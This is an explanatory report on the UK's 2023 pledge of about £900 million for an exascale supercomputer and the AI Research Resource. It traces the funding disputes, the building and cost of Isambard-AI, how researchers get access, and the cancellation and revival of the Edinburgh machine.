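# The UK's 2023 pledge of £900 million for an exascale supercomputer and an AI Research Resource

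## What the March 2023 Budget promised

On 15 March 2023 Jeremy Hunt, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (the UK's finance minister), promised about £900 million in his Budget for two computing projects. One was an exascale supercomputer, a machine able to do a billion billion calculations a second. The other was the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a shared computing service for artificial intelligence researchers. The AIRR's largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025. The exascale machine was planned for Edinburgh. A new government shelved it in August 2024 and revived it with new money in June 2025, but it still had no supplier in late 2026.

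Both projects were meant to supply compute, meaning computing power and the machines that provide it. A supercomputer consists of thousands of processors in one building, connected by a network fast enough for them all to work on a single problem. Scientists have long used supercomputers to simulate the climate, jet engines and molecules. AI researchers began using them later and mostly need accelerators, which are chips that do many calculations in parallel. The usual accelerator is a graphics processor, or GPU.

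### Exascale and "AI performance"

Engineers measure a computer's speed in floating-point operations per second, or flops, where each operation is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. A petaflop is a thousand million million operations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. An exascale machine can sustain at least one exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 64 binary digits, enough for about 16 significant decimal figures. Scientific simulations generally need that precision. A climate model runs in a very large number of small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so rounding errors can build up until the result is useless.

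The standard test of this kind of speed is Linpack, in which the machine solves a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The TOP500 list, published twice a year, ranks the world's supercomputers by their Linpack scores. Frontier, in the United States, led the November 2022 list with 1,102 petaflops, or 1.1 exaflops.

AI performance counts much less precise calculations than Linpack does. Training an AI model involves repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers by small amounts, and 16 or even 8 bits per number can be enough for this. Shorter numbers need less memory and simpler circuits, so the same chip can perform many more operations per second. A Linpack score is also measured, whereas AI performance is usually a theoretical peak, calculated by multiplying the top speed of one chip by the number of chips.

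The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), on which Hunt based his pledge, lists Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer from 2022, with a Linpack score of 175 petaflops and an AI performance of 10 exaflops, 57 times as much. Exascale is measured by the Linpack score, so Leonardo had less than a fifth of the performance of an exascale machine, even though its AI figure was ten times the one-exaflop threshold. The ratio between the two figures depends on the design of the chip, so there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other.

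### The review behind the pledge

*Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the trade association techUK, dates the government's first commitment to build an exascale machine to 2018, when UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research, drew up a national infrastructure roadmap. When a parliamentarian later asked for a timetable, ministers gave none and pointed to a review in progress, according to the answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. That review, the UK government's *Future of Compute Review* (2022), had begun in June 2022. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, chaired it. He and four colleagues from universities and industry reported on 6 March 2023, nine days before the Budget.

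Hunt's officials repeated in the Budget the panel's finding that the UK's most powerful computer ranked 28th in the world. This was ARCHER2, the national research machine in Edinburgh, with a Linpack score of about 20 petaflops. Frontier was some 55 times as fast. A single machine's rank is a rough guide to a country's standing, since one purchase can change it, but the Review's broader figures also showed the UK trailing other countries. It had 1.3% of the world's supercomputing capacity and came tenth among countries, down from 2005, when it was level with Japan and behind only the United States.

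The shortage was worse for AI. Researchers in the UK had access to fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the usual accelerator for large models. Leonardo alone had about 14,000, though AI researchers shared them with other scientists, and Meta had used 21,400. In one example the panel gave, a team from Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind needed 850,000 GPU-hours, or a thousand chips for five weeks, to solve quantum chemistry equations with neural networks. The team used a German machine because no British public facility could provide them. Some of the panel's other evidence was weaker. Much of it came from the directors and users of computing centres, who stood to gain from new machines, and the panel called the reports of AI researchers leaving the country anecdotal.

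Two of the panel's ten recommendations matter here. Recommendation 4 was a route to exascale in two phases:

- Phase 1, to begin immediately, was a machine of at least 250 petaflops, more than ten times the speed of ARCHER2.
- Phase 2 would add compatible hardware to reach at least one exaflop, within two years of phase 1 and no later than 2026.

The panel preferred a phased purchase to a single one because much British scientific software could not yet run well on an exascale machine. Programmers would have to rewrite it for accelerators, and the first phase would give them a machine to practise on. Suppliers had told the panel that a full machine would take about 18 months from contract to operation, so meeting the 2026 date required a signed contract by the middle of 2025.

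Recommendation 6 was to set up an AI Research Resource by summer 2023, with at least 3,000 top-specification accelerators. The panel based that number on the existing supply, other countries' purchases and the size of recent training runs. French researchers had trained BLOOM, a large language model, on 384 A100s over four months, so 3,000 chips would have been enough for seven such runs at once, with some left over for small experiments. Because large machines take time to buy, the panel suggested renting commercial cloud capacity in the meantime.

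The panel did not cost either recommendation, but for comparison it cited Frontier, at about $600 million (roughly £500 million at March 2023 exchange rates), and Jupiter, a planned European exascale machine with a budget of €500 million (roughly £440 million). The sum Hunt announced was therefore in the right range for one exascale machine and a much smaller AI service. It was also the first funding promised for a UK exascale system. UKRI's strategy was to have one by 2025, but the panel had found "no funding in place" to deliver it.

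### "In the region of £900 million"

In paragraph 3.92 of *Spring Budget 2023* (2023, HC 1183), HM Treasury said the government would invest "in the region of £900 million" in the exascale supercomputer and the AIRR together, "subject to the usual business case processes", with the first investments starting that year. Paragraph 4.104, in the chapter on policy decisions, repeats the sum and the condition and adds that the business case would "finalise exact details". Neither paragraph divides the money between the two projects. The paragraph after 3.92 covers a taskforce on AI models, which was a separate item.

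Hunt (2023) was firmer in *Spring Budget 2023 speech*, where he told MPs "I today commit around £900m of funding" and did not mention a business case. He named only the exascale supercomputer, and justified it by saying that AI "needs computing horsepower". Anyone who heard the speech without reading the document could fairly have concluded that the whole sum would go on one machine, mainly for AI. That conclusion had some basis, since the panel did want accelerators for AI in the exascale system, but it combined two projects that the Treasury had listed separately.

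Later accounts of the pledge were less precise. The next day, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was to run both projects, described the plans in *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science* (2023), a UK government press release. It gave the figure as "around £1 billion" in the summary at the top and "around £900 million" in the body. The trade magazine Computing reported in *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer* that the government had "allocated" the money, but it had not done so in the public finance sense of the word.

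On Budget day, a parliamentarian asked DSIT in a written question which department's budget the £900 million would come from and whether the government would publish a timeframe for spending it. In his written answer of 22 March, *ICT*, the minister George Freeman (2023) named no department and gave no dates. He repeated the Budget wording, including its condition, and said that further information would follow once the business case processes had concluded.

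### How an announcement becomes money

Freeman's reply was evasive, but it accurately described where the project stood. A minister's announcement commits the government politically but not legally. Officials must then write a business case setting out why the project is needed, what the alternatives are, what it will cost over its life and who will run it. For a large project, they normally do this in three rounds of increasing detail, and the Treasury has to approve the result.

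The Treasury allocates money to a department's budget for particular years, usually in a multi-year Spending Review, and Parliament then approves the funds each year. DSIT can pass its share to UKRI, which runs the national computing programmes. The final step is a contract with a supplier. Once it is signed, the public body owes the money and cancelling it costs money. Before then, a minister can drop the project and lose little beyond what has already been spent on preparation. In practice, the stages overlap. A department may hold an allocation before the business case is finished, and final approval often comes just before the contract is signed.

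In March 2023 the £900 million was at the first of these stages. A table in the Budget document supports this reading. It lists 84 numbered decisions that directly affect government borrowing up to 2027–28, including any change to total departmental budgets. A prize of £1 million a year for AI research, which Hunt announced in the same speech, has its own line, but the £900 million does not. The most likely explanation is that the Treasury did not add the sum to total planned spending, and expected it to come out of existing capital budgets or a later settlement. The omission was not unusual, since the £20 billion that Hunt offered for carbon capture and the £2.5 billion for quantum technology have no line either.

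The timing weakened the promise further, because the Spending Review then in force ran only to 2024–25. For the three years after that, the Treasury had planned a total for capital spending but had not divided it among departments. If the exascale machine arrived in 2026, as the panel wanted, much of the bill would probably fall in years for which DSIT had no budget.

Some people in the field objected to the condition itself. *The UK’s lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute*, in Times Higher Education, complained that supporters of supercomputing had to lobby and plead special cases repeatedly, and that the exascale money still depended on a business case. The criticism of short-term funding has force, and the panel had said much the same about piecemeal purchases. But the condition is not strong evidence of special doubt about the supercomputer, because the Treasury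 attached the same one to £1.5 million for repairing a bridge in Moray.

### The ledger to July 2024

The split of the £900 million emerged only gradually. When UKRI named Edinburgh as the likely site later in 2023, in *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced*, it still described the funding as part of around £900 million for both projects. The AIRR's share appeared on 1 November 2023, the first day of the UK's AI Safety Summit, when ministers raised it to £300 million. In *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, UKRI described this as triple the £100 million in the Spring Budget. The UK government also gave the earlier figure as £100 million "announced in March 2023", although the Budget paragraphs on the pledge give only the joint sum.

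That leaves about £800 million for exascale. This figure is inferred by subtraction from the March total, but it matches the sum in accounts of the machine's cancellation in August 2024. The original £100 million would have provided about £33,000 for each of the 3,000 accelerators the panel had asked for, before paying for the building, network and electricity. Later in November 2023, in the Autumn Statement, Hunt promised a further £500 million for AI computing.

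| Date | Announcement | Exascale | AI computing | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2023 | Spring Budget | about £800m (inferred) | about £100m | about £900m |
| 1 November 2023 | AIRR raised to £300m | about £800m | £300m | about £1.1bn |
| November 2023 | Autumn Statement, a further £500m | about £800m | £800m | about £1.6bn |

The table counts the AIRR's extra £200 million as an addition to the March pledge, not a transfer from the exascale project. On that basis, ministers had announced about £1.6 billion by the time the Conservatives lost office in July 2024.

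Later reports use other totals because they count different commitments. The £1.3 billion figure combines the £800 million for exascale with £500 million from the Autumn Statement, the two sums that the new government shelved in August 2024, calling them unfunded. It excludes the £300 million for the AIRR, which went ahead. The £1.5 billion figure could be the running total of £1.6 billion rounded down, or DSIT's "around £1 billion" of March 2023 plus the later £500 million. Both figures include money that Hunt promised eight months after the Budget, so neither represents the original pledge of £900 million.

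## The AI Research Resource and Isambard-AI

DSIT chose the main site for the AI Research Resource based on who could be ready soonest. In early July 2023 officials asked the organisations that run British supercomputers which of them could supply space, power and support for a large AI machine within 12 months. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) explain in *Isambard-AI* that the University of Bristol had a head start because their team was already building a smaller supercomputer, Isambard 3, in the car park of a research centre on the edge of the city. The site had room for a second machine and a power supply of up to 5 megawatts.

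In mid-July Bristol proposed a system of 3,000 GPUs, the number the Future of Compute panel had recommended. DSIT held its first call with the university on 18 August and, a few weeks later, asked for the largest machine that 5 megawatts could run. Ministers announced the award on 13 September. After a quick procurement, the university signed up Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker, in mid-October. HPE and Nvidia fitted 5,448 GPUs within the power limit, so the electricity available at one science park determined the size of the UK's main AI machine, rather than an estimate of what researchers needed.

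### Building in two phases

Phase 1 was a single cabinet of 168 GPUs. HPE put it in the prefabricated data centre HPE had designed for Isambard 3. The data centre arrived on lorries on 11 March 2024, and workers assembled it in 24 hours. On 26 March the team switched on the cabinet and repeated the factory tests. The cabinet reached 7.4 petaflops on Linpack, according to HPCwire's *UK’s Isambard-AI Supercomputer Goes Online, Ranking 2nd Greenest Globally*. Researchers could practise on it while construction continued. In the first months of 2025 almost 60 projects used about 100,000 GPU-hours on it, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025).

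Phase 2 added the other 5,280 GPUs in a second prefabricated data centre next door. HPE installed them in early 2025, and Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, opened the full machine on 17 July. The University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* says the project took "just under 24 months", compared with a usual four to five years. It still missed the team's own target, as McIntosh-Smith and colleagues had expected in April 2024 that the full system would be in production by the end of that year.

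Most of the time saved came from using a modular data centre, which a factory can make while contractors prepare the ground. A conventional computer hall has to be finished before anyone can install a computer in it. The science park also offered planning decisions in eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the centre of Bristol. The team had just been through the same process with Isambard 3, on the same site and with the same supplier.

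### Inside the machine

Isambard-AI is built from Nvidia's GH200 "superchips", each of which joins a central processor (CPU) to an H100 GPU. The CPU has 72 cores and 120 gigabytes of memory, and it runs the operating system and prepares data. The GPU has 96 gigabytes of faster memory and does most of the arithmetic. The link between them carries about 900 gigabytes per second, which is faster than in many computers, so a program can keep part of a large model in the CPU's memory with less delay when the GPU needs it.

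The machine has 1,362 nodes, each with four superchips and a total of 864 gigabytes of memory. Each superchip has its own connection to HPE's Slingshot network, which lets thousands of GPUs exchange results while they train one model. The phase 2 nodes fill 12 HPE Cray EX cabinets, with 440 GPUs in each. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues needed that density because they had only about 550 square metres for the computer and all its power and cooling equipment.

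Packing the chips so tightly makes heat the main engineering problem. At around 600 watts each, the superchips alone would draw about 3.3 of the site's 5 megawatts. Fans would struggle to cool them, so a mixture of water and coolant flows through small pipes inside the computer and carries the heat outdoors. The liquid can enter at up to 32°C and still cool the chips, so in Bristol's climate the site should rarely need refrigeration. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* gives a power usage effectiveness of about 1.06. This is the site's total energy use divided by the computer's own, so cooling and other overheads add only about 6%.

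The software also differs from that of a traditional supercomputer. Scientists who run simulations usually log in through a text terminal and submit jobs to a queue. Many AI researchers learned to work on commercial cloud services, so the Bristol team built a web portal where users can run code in interactive notebooks.

### A fifth of an exaflop, or 21 exaflops

TOP500 lists Isambard-AI with a Linpack score of 216.5 petaflops, which put it 11th in the world in June 2025. That is about eleven times the speed of ARCHER2 and about a fifth of exascale. Lockwood's *Isambard AI* reports that the test used only 1,260 of the 1,362 nodes, so the score slightly understates the full machine's speed. At the same speed per node, the full system would reach about 234 petaflops.

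The university and the government usually advertise a different number, 21 exaflops of AI performance, which is 97 times the Linpack score. Dividing 21 exaflops by 5,448 chips gives 3.85 petaflops per chip. In its datasheet for the GH200, NVIDIA (2023) lists a peak speed for each number format, and only one kind of floating-point arithmetic comes close:

| Arithmetic | Peak per chip (petaflops) | Peak for 5,448 chips (exaflops) |
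|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.067 | 0.37 |
| 16-bit | 0.99 | 5.4 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 | 10.8 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3.96 | 21.6 |

Sparsity lets the chip skip multiplications by zero in models where developers have set half the numbers to zero in a regular pattern. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. Few training runs use sparsity. Without it, the theoretical ceiling is about 10.8 exaflops for 8-bit work and about 5.4 for 16-bit work, which is still common in research.

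The choice of speed figure also affects the comparisons in press releases. Bristol's launch announcement claimed that Isambard-AI could do in one second what would take the world's population 80 years. The claim is correct at 21 exaflops, if eight billion people each do one calculation per second. At the Linpack speed, they would need about ten months.

### Dawn, and what the first stage cost

The AIRR's other machine is Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, which has 1,024 Intel GPUs in Dell servers. Dawn and Isambard-AI together have 6,472 accelerators, more than twice as many as the panel had asked for. Dawn provides only about 2 exaflops of AI performance, compared with Isambard-AI's 21.

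Reported figures for the cost of this first stage differ mostly in whether they include Dawn and the cost of running the machines.

| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| £225m | Isambard-AI, as built | University of Bristol |
| £250m | First stage of the AIRR, both machines | Salmon |
| £300m | The AIRR budget announced in November 2023 | UKRI |
| Over £300m | Isambard-AI, including five to six years of running costs | McIntosh-Smith and colleagues |
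| About £350m | Both machines, up to 2030 | UK government |

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) gives the £250 million figure, and the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* gives the £350 million. If £225 million of the £250 million went on Isambard-AI, about £25 million was left for Dawn and everything else. Ministers announced £300 million as the budget for the whole AIRR, while McIntosh-Smith and colleagues gave the same figure as an estimate of one machine's lifetime cost, with electricity as the largest running cost. A columnist's figure of $300 million is the £225 million converted to dollars.

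Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per GPU, including the data centre and cooling. At that price, the £100 million first set aside for the AIRR would have bought about 2,400 GPUs, fewer than the 3,000 the panel recommended. The AIRR therefore needed the extra money of November 2023 to meet the recommendation as well as to exceed it.

### Who can use it

Researchers, public bodies, start-ups and small and medium-sized companies can apply to use the AIRR, provided that they do the work in the UK. UKRI runs several routes, which differ mainly in how much time they offer:

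- Gateway is for newcomers from universities, companies or other organisations, and offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months.
- Rapid Access gives smaller companies up to 20,000 GPU-hours over three months to develop products.
- Larger projects apply through occasional calls. The biggest so far, which closed in July 2026, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project on Isambard-AI.

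Ten thousand GPU-hours would run about five GPUs for three months, while 1.4 million would keep 160 busy for a year. The larger award would have covered the 850,000 GPU-hour chemistry project that Imperial College London and DeepMind had to take to Germany. But the July call offered only 8 million GPU-hours in total, enough for no more than five projects at the maximum size. That is about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

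Under the UK government's *AI open access call*, applicants review up to five of each other's proposals, and anyone who fails to do so is disqualified. Proposals then fall into three tiers, and those in the top tier get priority. UKRI can use a partial lottery to choose between proposals of similar quality. A joint team from UKRI and BIST, DSIT's successor, makes the final decision. Scientific merit and alignment with government priorities, such as fusion energy and medical research, both count. Officials can pause a project if an urgent national need arises.

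Users pay no fee for computing time. In *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, Olson (2026) asked McIntosh-Smith why not, given the demand, and McIntosh-Smith replied that charging would push out some socially valuable projects. Companies still bear some of the cost of their projects, because UK subsidy law treats free computing time as state support. In the July call, computing time could make up at most 70% of the cost of a small company's research project, or 45% if the company was developing something closer to a product, and the company had to fund the rest.

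According to Olson, about three quarters of the time on Isambard-AI goes to academic research and a quarter to companies. The academic users include an Oxford group working on personalised cancer vaccines and an Imperial team building a model to detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood test. The companies include Cosine, a start-up that is training a language model, partly on British data, to sell to banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers.

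Some capacity is outside the open competition. The government's Sovereign AI fund, which has up to £500 million to back British AI companies, can give the firms it supports dedicated time on Isambard-AI. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised this access, along with a separate share for the AI Security Institute's safety research, and let both bodies decide how to use their time. It gave no percentages for either share, so it does not show how much of the machine remains for everyone else.

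### Heavy use and early returns

In November 2026 BIST published an evaluation of the AIRR's first stage by the consultancy London Economics. The consultants counted 414 projects from 43 UK universities, which were the heaviest users, and surveyed the people running projects on the machines. According to Salmon, the vast majority of respondents said that the benefits outweighed the time and effort of getting access, and about two fifths said that access had led to new products, services or other innovations. The consultants called the speed of construction "remarkable". They found enough capacity for demand in the period they studied, but warned that limited capacity already appeared to be starting to hold down measured demand, particularly as the Sovereign AI fund began to allocate time on the machines.

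The project count is good evidence that the service reached well beyond Bristol and Cambridge, but the survey is weaker evidence of what the machines achieved. All the respondents had received free computing time and had a reason to want more, and applicants who were turned down would probably have answered differently. "New innovations" can mean anything from a product on sale to a promising piece of code. In a May 2026 survey cited by Olson, 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they could not have done their work without free access. That may well be true, but they too had a strong incentive to say so.

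A companion report estimated that public spending on AI computing returns £6 for every £1. The estimate probably came from a £214,422 contract, which Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts, describes as research to develop a framework for quantifying such benefits. It covers the UK's AI computing investments in general, so it is not a measured return on Isambard-AI. If it applied to the £250 million first stage, the benefits would be £1.5 billion, most of which would have to come after the report, since the full machine had been open for only 16 months when it was published. Researchers can use this kind of model to work out which assumptions would make the investment worthwhile, but not to establish that the benefits have arrived or how much of the research would have gone ahead on other machines.

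By December 2026 Isambard-AI was running at over 90% of capacity, Olson reports, and some applicants had asked for ten times the time available. That is close to full for a shared machine, which needs a little spare capacity to keep queues short. This demand shows that researchers want the service when it is free, but it is little evidence of how valuable their work on it is.

Demand elsewhere is far larger. Technopolis, another consultancy working for BIST, estimated that UK users need 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of demand. The two estimates are hard to reconcile if both refer to GPU-hours, because Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million a year, or about 0.1% of 33 billion. The 15% may instead describe the users Technopolis surveyed, and Technopolis acknowledged that existing users of national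 facilities were probably over-represented in its survey.

Isambard-AI fell from 11th place in November 2025 to 15th a year later, and Dawn dropped from 92nd to 117th, as other countries kept building supercomputers. A supercomputer's ranking starts to decline soon after it opens, even if the machine gets no slower.

### Twentyfold by 2030

In January 2025, ministers adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals for expanding the UK's AI industry, and promised to increase the AIRR's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. Six months later, in the Compute Roadmap, DSIT allocated over £1 billion to the target, which it defined as growth from 21 AI exaflops to 420. This new money was separate from the £500 million for AI computing that the government had cancelled in 2024. DSIT expected spending to rise gradually and pass £300 million in 2029.

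The budget depends on computing becoming much cheaper. Isambard-AI cost about £10.7 million per AI exaflop, whereas £1 billion for another 399 exaflops works out at £2.5 million each, and some of that money will have to pay for electricity and staff. A fall to a quarter of the price is plausible over five years, given how quickly chips improve, but part of it may come from counting calculations at lower precision. DSIT defined an AI exaflop as a billion billion calculations per second without specifying a precision, and Nvidia's newer chips can work with 4-bit numbers, which gives an even higher peak speed. The AIRR could therefore reach 420 exaflops without becoming twenty times as useful to a researcher who needs 16-bit arithmetic.

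DSIT plans to buy the capacity through dedicated supercomputers, rented cloud services, and partnerships in which private companies might build and run machines for public use. It has also reserved a portion for new kinds of chip. In November 2025, the Sovereign AI Unit, which runs the fund, made a related commitment of £100 million to buy systems for the AIRR that specialise in inference (running models that are already trained). Influence's *November AI policy update* (2025) describes this as an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to buy a product before it is ready to give suppliers a reason to develop it.

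Less had reached users by late 2026. In January the government announced £36 million to upgrade Dawn. UKRI has up to £250 million for cloud computing, separate from the £250 million first stage. In July it ran a pilot, open to applications for one week, that offered researchers credits to spend with commercial providers. That month, the UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2025) still listed only Isambard-AI and Dawn, whose combined 23 exaflops are about 5% of the 2030 target. The Bristol team wants to build a larger machine in the field opposite Isambard-AI and has secured ten times as much electrical power for it, but was still looking for funding in December 2026.

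## The Edinburgh supercomputer: chosen, shelved and revived

In October 2023, less than four weeks after awarding Isambard-AI to Bristol, ministers announced the University of Edinburgh as the preferred site for the exascale machine. UKRI selected Edinburgh after ranking the candidates. The choice covered only the first of the two phases that the Future of Compute panel had recommended, and it depended on approval of a full business case. UKRI planned to appoint a supplier to install the first part of the system in 2025.

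Edinburgh was a natural choice. The university's supercomputing centre, EPCC, ran ARCHER2 and had hosted several earlier national machines. It also had a large electricity supply, which can take years to arrange. In a history of its data centre, EPCC (2026) dates a fourth computer room and a much larger power supply to December 2020. Newspapers later reported that the university had spent £31 million on a new wing for the exascale machine. If that wing is the fourth computer room, as seems likely, the university built it more than two years before Hunt promised any money.

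The publicity described a bigger machine than the one UKRI was about to buy. In *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing*, Data-Driven Innovation, a regional technology programme, promised a computer 50 times faster than any in the country. That figure applies to the finished exascale system. A first phase at the panel's recommended minimum size would have been about 13 times as fast as ARCHER2.

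Progress after that was slow. In April 2024 Saqib Bhatti, a minister at DSIT, told an MP that the department was talking to suppliers before inviting bids. On 25 July, three weeks after the general election, the new Labour minister Feryal Clark replied to a similar question that the programme still needed business case approvals from the government. Sixteen months after the Budget, the project had a preferred site but no supplier.

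### The decision of August 2024

On 2 August 2024 DSIT confirmed that it would not go ahead with £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced. The Edinburgh machine accounted for £800 million, and the other £500 million was the extra money for AI computing that Hunt had promised in November 2023. DSIT kept the £300 million for the AIRR because, as The Herald reported, it had already distributed that money. Rachel Reeves, the new Chancellor, had said days earlier that the Conservatives had left a £22 billion hole in the public finances. DSIT described the cuts as a response to "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments".

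The AIRR and the Edinburgh machine both began with the same sentence in the Budget, with the same condition attached. By August 2024, the AIRR project in Bristol had a signed contract and a working first cabinet, and cancelling it would have wasted much of the money already spent. Dropping the Edinburgh project cost the Treasury little, but it left the university with a building designed for a computer that was no longer coming.

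### Was the project "unfunded"?

DSIT originally claimed only that the previous government's spending plans contained no new money for the projects. Clark repeated this in September 2024, writing that ministers had announced the exascale project in the 2023 Budget "but no new funding was allocated for it".

According to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, told the committee on 5 November that he had not cut anything, because "the programme did not exist in the first place". He complained that nobody had shown him "a single piece of paper with DSIT written on the top" that confirmed the funding. Kyle said he had three choices: take the money from the rest of his budget, keep talking about the project without admitting that it had no money, or look for new money, which "just simply was not there".

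The Conservatives rejected this account. Andrew Griffith, science minister until the election, replied in August that his government had raised public research spending to a record £20 billion for 2024–25. He said the exascale computer was one of the beneficiaries, and that his party's manifesto had promised a further 10% increase. In 2025 Alan Mak, then shadow technology secretary, told the Commons that the Conservatives had "fully funded" the machine. Kyle answered that the "money never existed", according to The Stack's *Labour does a Scottish supercomputer U-turn*.

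Mak's claim is the weakest of these. Nobody had approved the business case when the Conservatives left office, and departmental budgets ran only to March 2025. Griffith's argument is better, since a record research budget could have paid for design work and perhaps the first equipment. But that budget covered only one year, and the losing party's manifesto promise did not give the department any money. The evidence supports DSIT on the narrow question of whether it had an allocation for an £800 million computer.

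Kyle's stronger claim, that there was no programme, goes too far, because UKRI had chosen a site and was talking to suppliers. Kyle also told the committee that prime ministers and chancellors had announced some large programmes "verbally", but the Treasury had printed this one, with its condition, in the Budget document. *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, instead says that DSIT and UKRI had developed a proposal for an exascale system, which was then cancelled because of "short-term affordability challenges".

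Most of the dispute is about the word "new", since the Treasury may have expected DSIT to pay for the machine out of its existing budget. Kyle raised this option himself but rejected it because it would have taken £800 million from other research. He was right that he had inherited an unfunded promise, but his government still chose to drop the project. Neither of the two senior DSIT officials beside him at the hearing added any figures to his answer.

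### Lobbying and criticism

Sir Peter Mathieson, the university's principal, asked for an urgent meeting with Kyle. He told staff by email that Edinburgh would "lobby strongly for the investment to be reinstated", the trade publication DCD reported. John Womersley, a former head of one of the UK's research councils who was advising the university, told Times Higher Education that people in Edinburgh knew the project "wasn't nailed down" but had expected it to go ahead. He compared the decision to Rishi Sunak's cancellation of the northern leg of the HS2 railway and said it showed the Treasury was in charge.

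Womersley also said that for every problem that needs an exascale machine, about ten need a tenth of the power and a hundred need a hundredth, so a country should not put too much of its money into its single largest computer. This weakened the case for an exascale machine, and it is more persuasive coming from an ally of the university.

The sharpest criticism came from Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*. Peter Coveney runs a computational science centre at University College London and simulates blood flow on some of the world's largest supercomputers. Roger Highfield is science director of the Science Museum. They argued that the United States, China, Japan and others had spent more than a decade preparing for exascale while British ministers started and stopped work on it. They had doubted from the beginning where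 the £900 million would come from, so they agreed with Kyle about the money, but they condemned the policy that had produced the problem.

Coveney and Highfield also objected to ministers treating GPUs as equipment for AI alone. They wrote that policymakers had kept simulation scientists "at arm's length" from Isambard-AI, although its chips suit many simulations. If they are right, the cuts hit these scientists hardest, because the surviving part of the pledge was not intended for them.

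Coveney and Highfield had asked for a long-term plan and said the country did not need another review. The government replied by pointing to a review already under way, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, led by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Kyle told the Lords that his own proposals would be "fully costed, fully funded". In an undated statement, apparently from this period, UKRI said it was developing the case for a large "heterogeneous" service, which would combine different kinds of processor and go ahead only if funding was found.

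By the end of May 2025, EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, had told a meeting in London that the UK was not going to have an exascale system, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Event summary*. His slides, published by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2025), listed three exascale machines in the United States, one about to open in Germany and another planned in France. He pointed out that Finland, with an economy one-eleventh the size of the UK's, had just secured €612 million for a new supercomputing project.

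### What came back in June 2025

Less than two weeks later, on 11 June, Reeves's Spending Review included up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. The government had taken the third of Kyle's choices after all and found new money. DSIT now had the allocation for the project that it had lacked in 2023.

| | Plan of 2023 | Revived project, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Exascale supercomputer | Next National Supercomputer |
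| Site | Edinburgh | Edinburgh |
| Money | About £800m, announced | Up to £750m, allocated |
| Speed | One exaflop after two phases | One exaflop in the best case |
| First installation | 2025 | 2027 |
| Target date | Exascale by 2026 | Service in early 2028 |

The government no longer promises that the revived supercomputer will be exascale. *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* does not use the word. Officials promised only that the machine would "vastly exceed" ARCHER2, and said that DSIT and UKRI would choose a size that offered value for money and met users' needs. UKRI gave no target speed when it described the machine to suppliers that October. By March 2026 the National Audit Office expected exascale performance only "in the best-case scenario".

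The new, slightly smaller sum may not cover the same things as the old one. The £750 million pays for building the machine and running it for five years, plus a reserve for unexpected costs. Much of it will go on electricity, since the new machine could use up to eight times as much as ARCHER2. In a procurement record published by the Cabinet Office (2026), UKRI put the budget for the computer itself at £300 million to £330 million including VAT, or at most 44% of the total. Frontier cost about £500 million, so UKRI can reach an exaflop within its budget only if prices have fallen considerably since Frontier was built.

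### Buying the machine

UKRI announced in October 2025 that it would soon seek bids. It planned to publish the formal notice in early February 2026, once DSIT and the Treasury had approved the business case, and to start the contract in September. It missed both dates. On 30 July 2026 it amended its announcement to say that the purchase was exempt on national security grounds from the Procurement Act 2023, the law that normally governs public contracts. UKRI told suppliers to disregard the rest of the announcement.

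UKRI had moved the competition outside the Act, although the amendment on its own could look like a second cancellation. Parsons wrote in EPCC's autumn newsletter that procurement had started at the end of July and that he expected a winner in early 2027. He described the machine as a large GPU-based system similar to those now appearing elsewhere in Europe. The public will probably learn less about the bids and the price, because the Act's usual disclosure rules will not apply.

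EPCC expects the service to open in the first quarter of 2028, about a year after UKRI chooses the supplier. That is tight compared with the 18 months the Future of Compute panel expected for a full exascale machine, although a smaller one could be quicker. ARCHER2 opened 18 months late because its new hardware and software needed more testing than expected. Parsons hopes for a smoother handover this time because EPCC is taking part in the procurement for the first time, and he chairs the group in charge.

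The building work is going better. EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reports that the contractor had finished the steel frame by September 2026 and that the project was on schedule. The extension will increase the computer room's power capacity from 6 to 30 megawatts, with 24 megawatts for the supercomputer. Those 24 megawatts are about 14 times the average consumption of Edinburgh Airport and nearly five times the power supply of the Isambard-AI site. Cooling and electrical equipment will fill about 70% of the building.

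The National Audit Office found that the supercomputer could start up in 2027 only because the University of Edinburgh had already paid for a 30-megawatt grid connection. A new connection can take several years.

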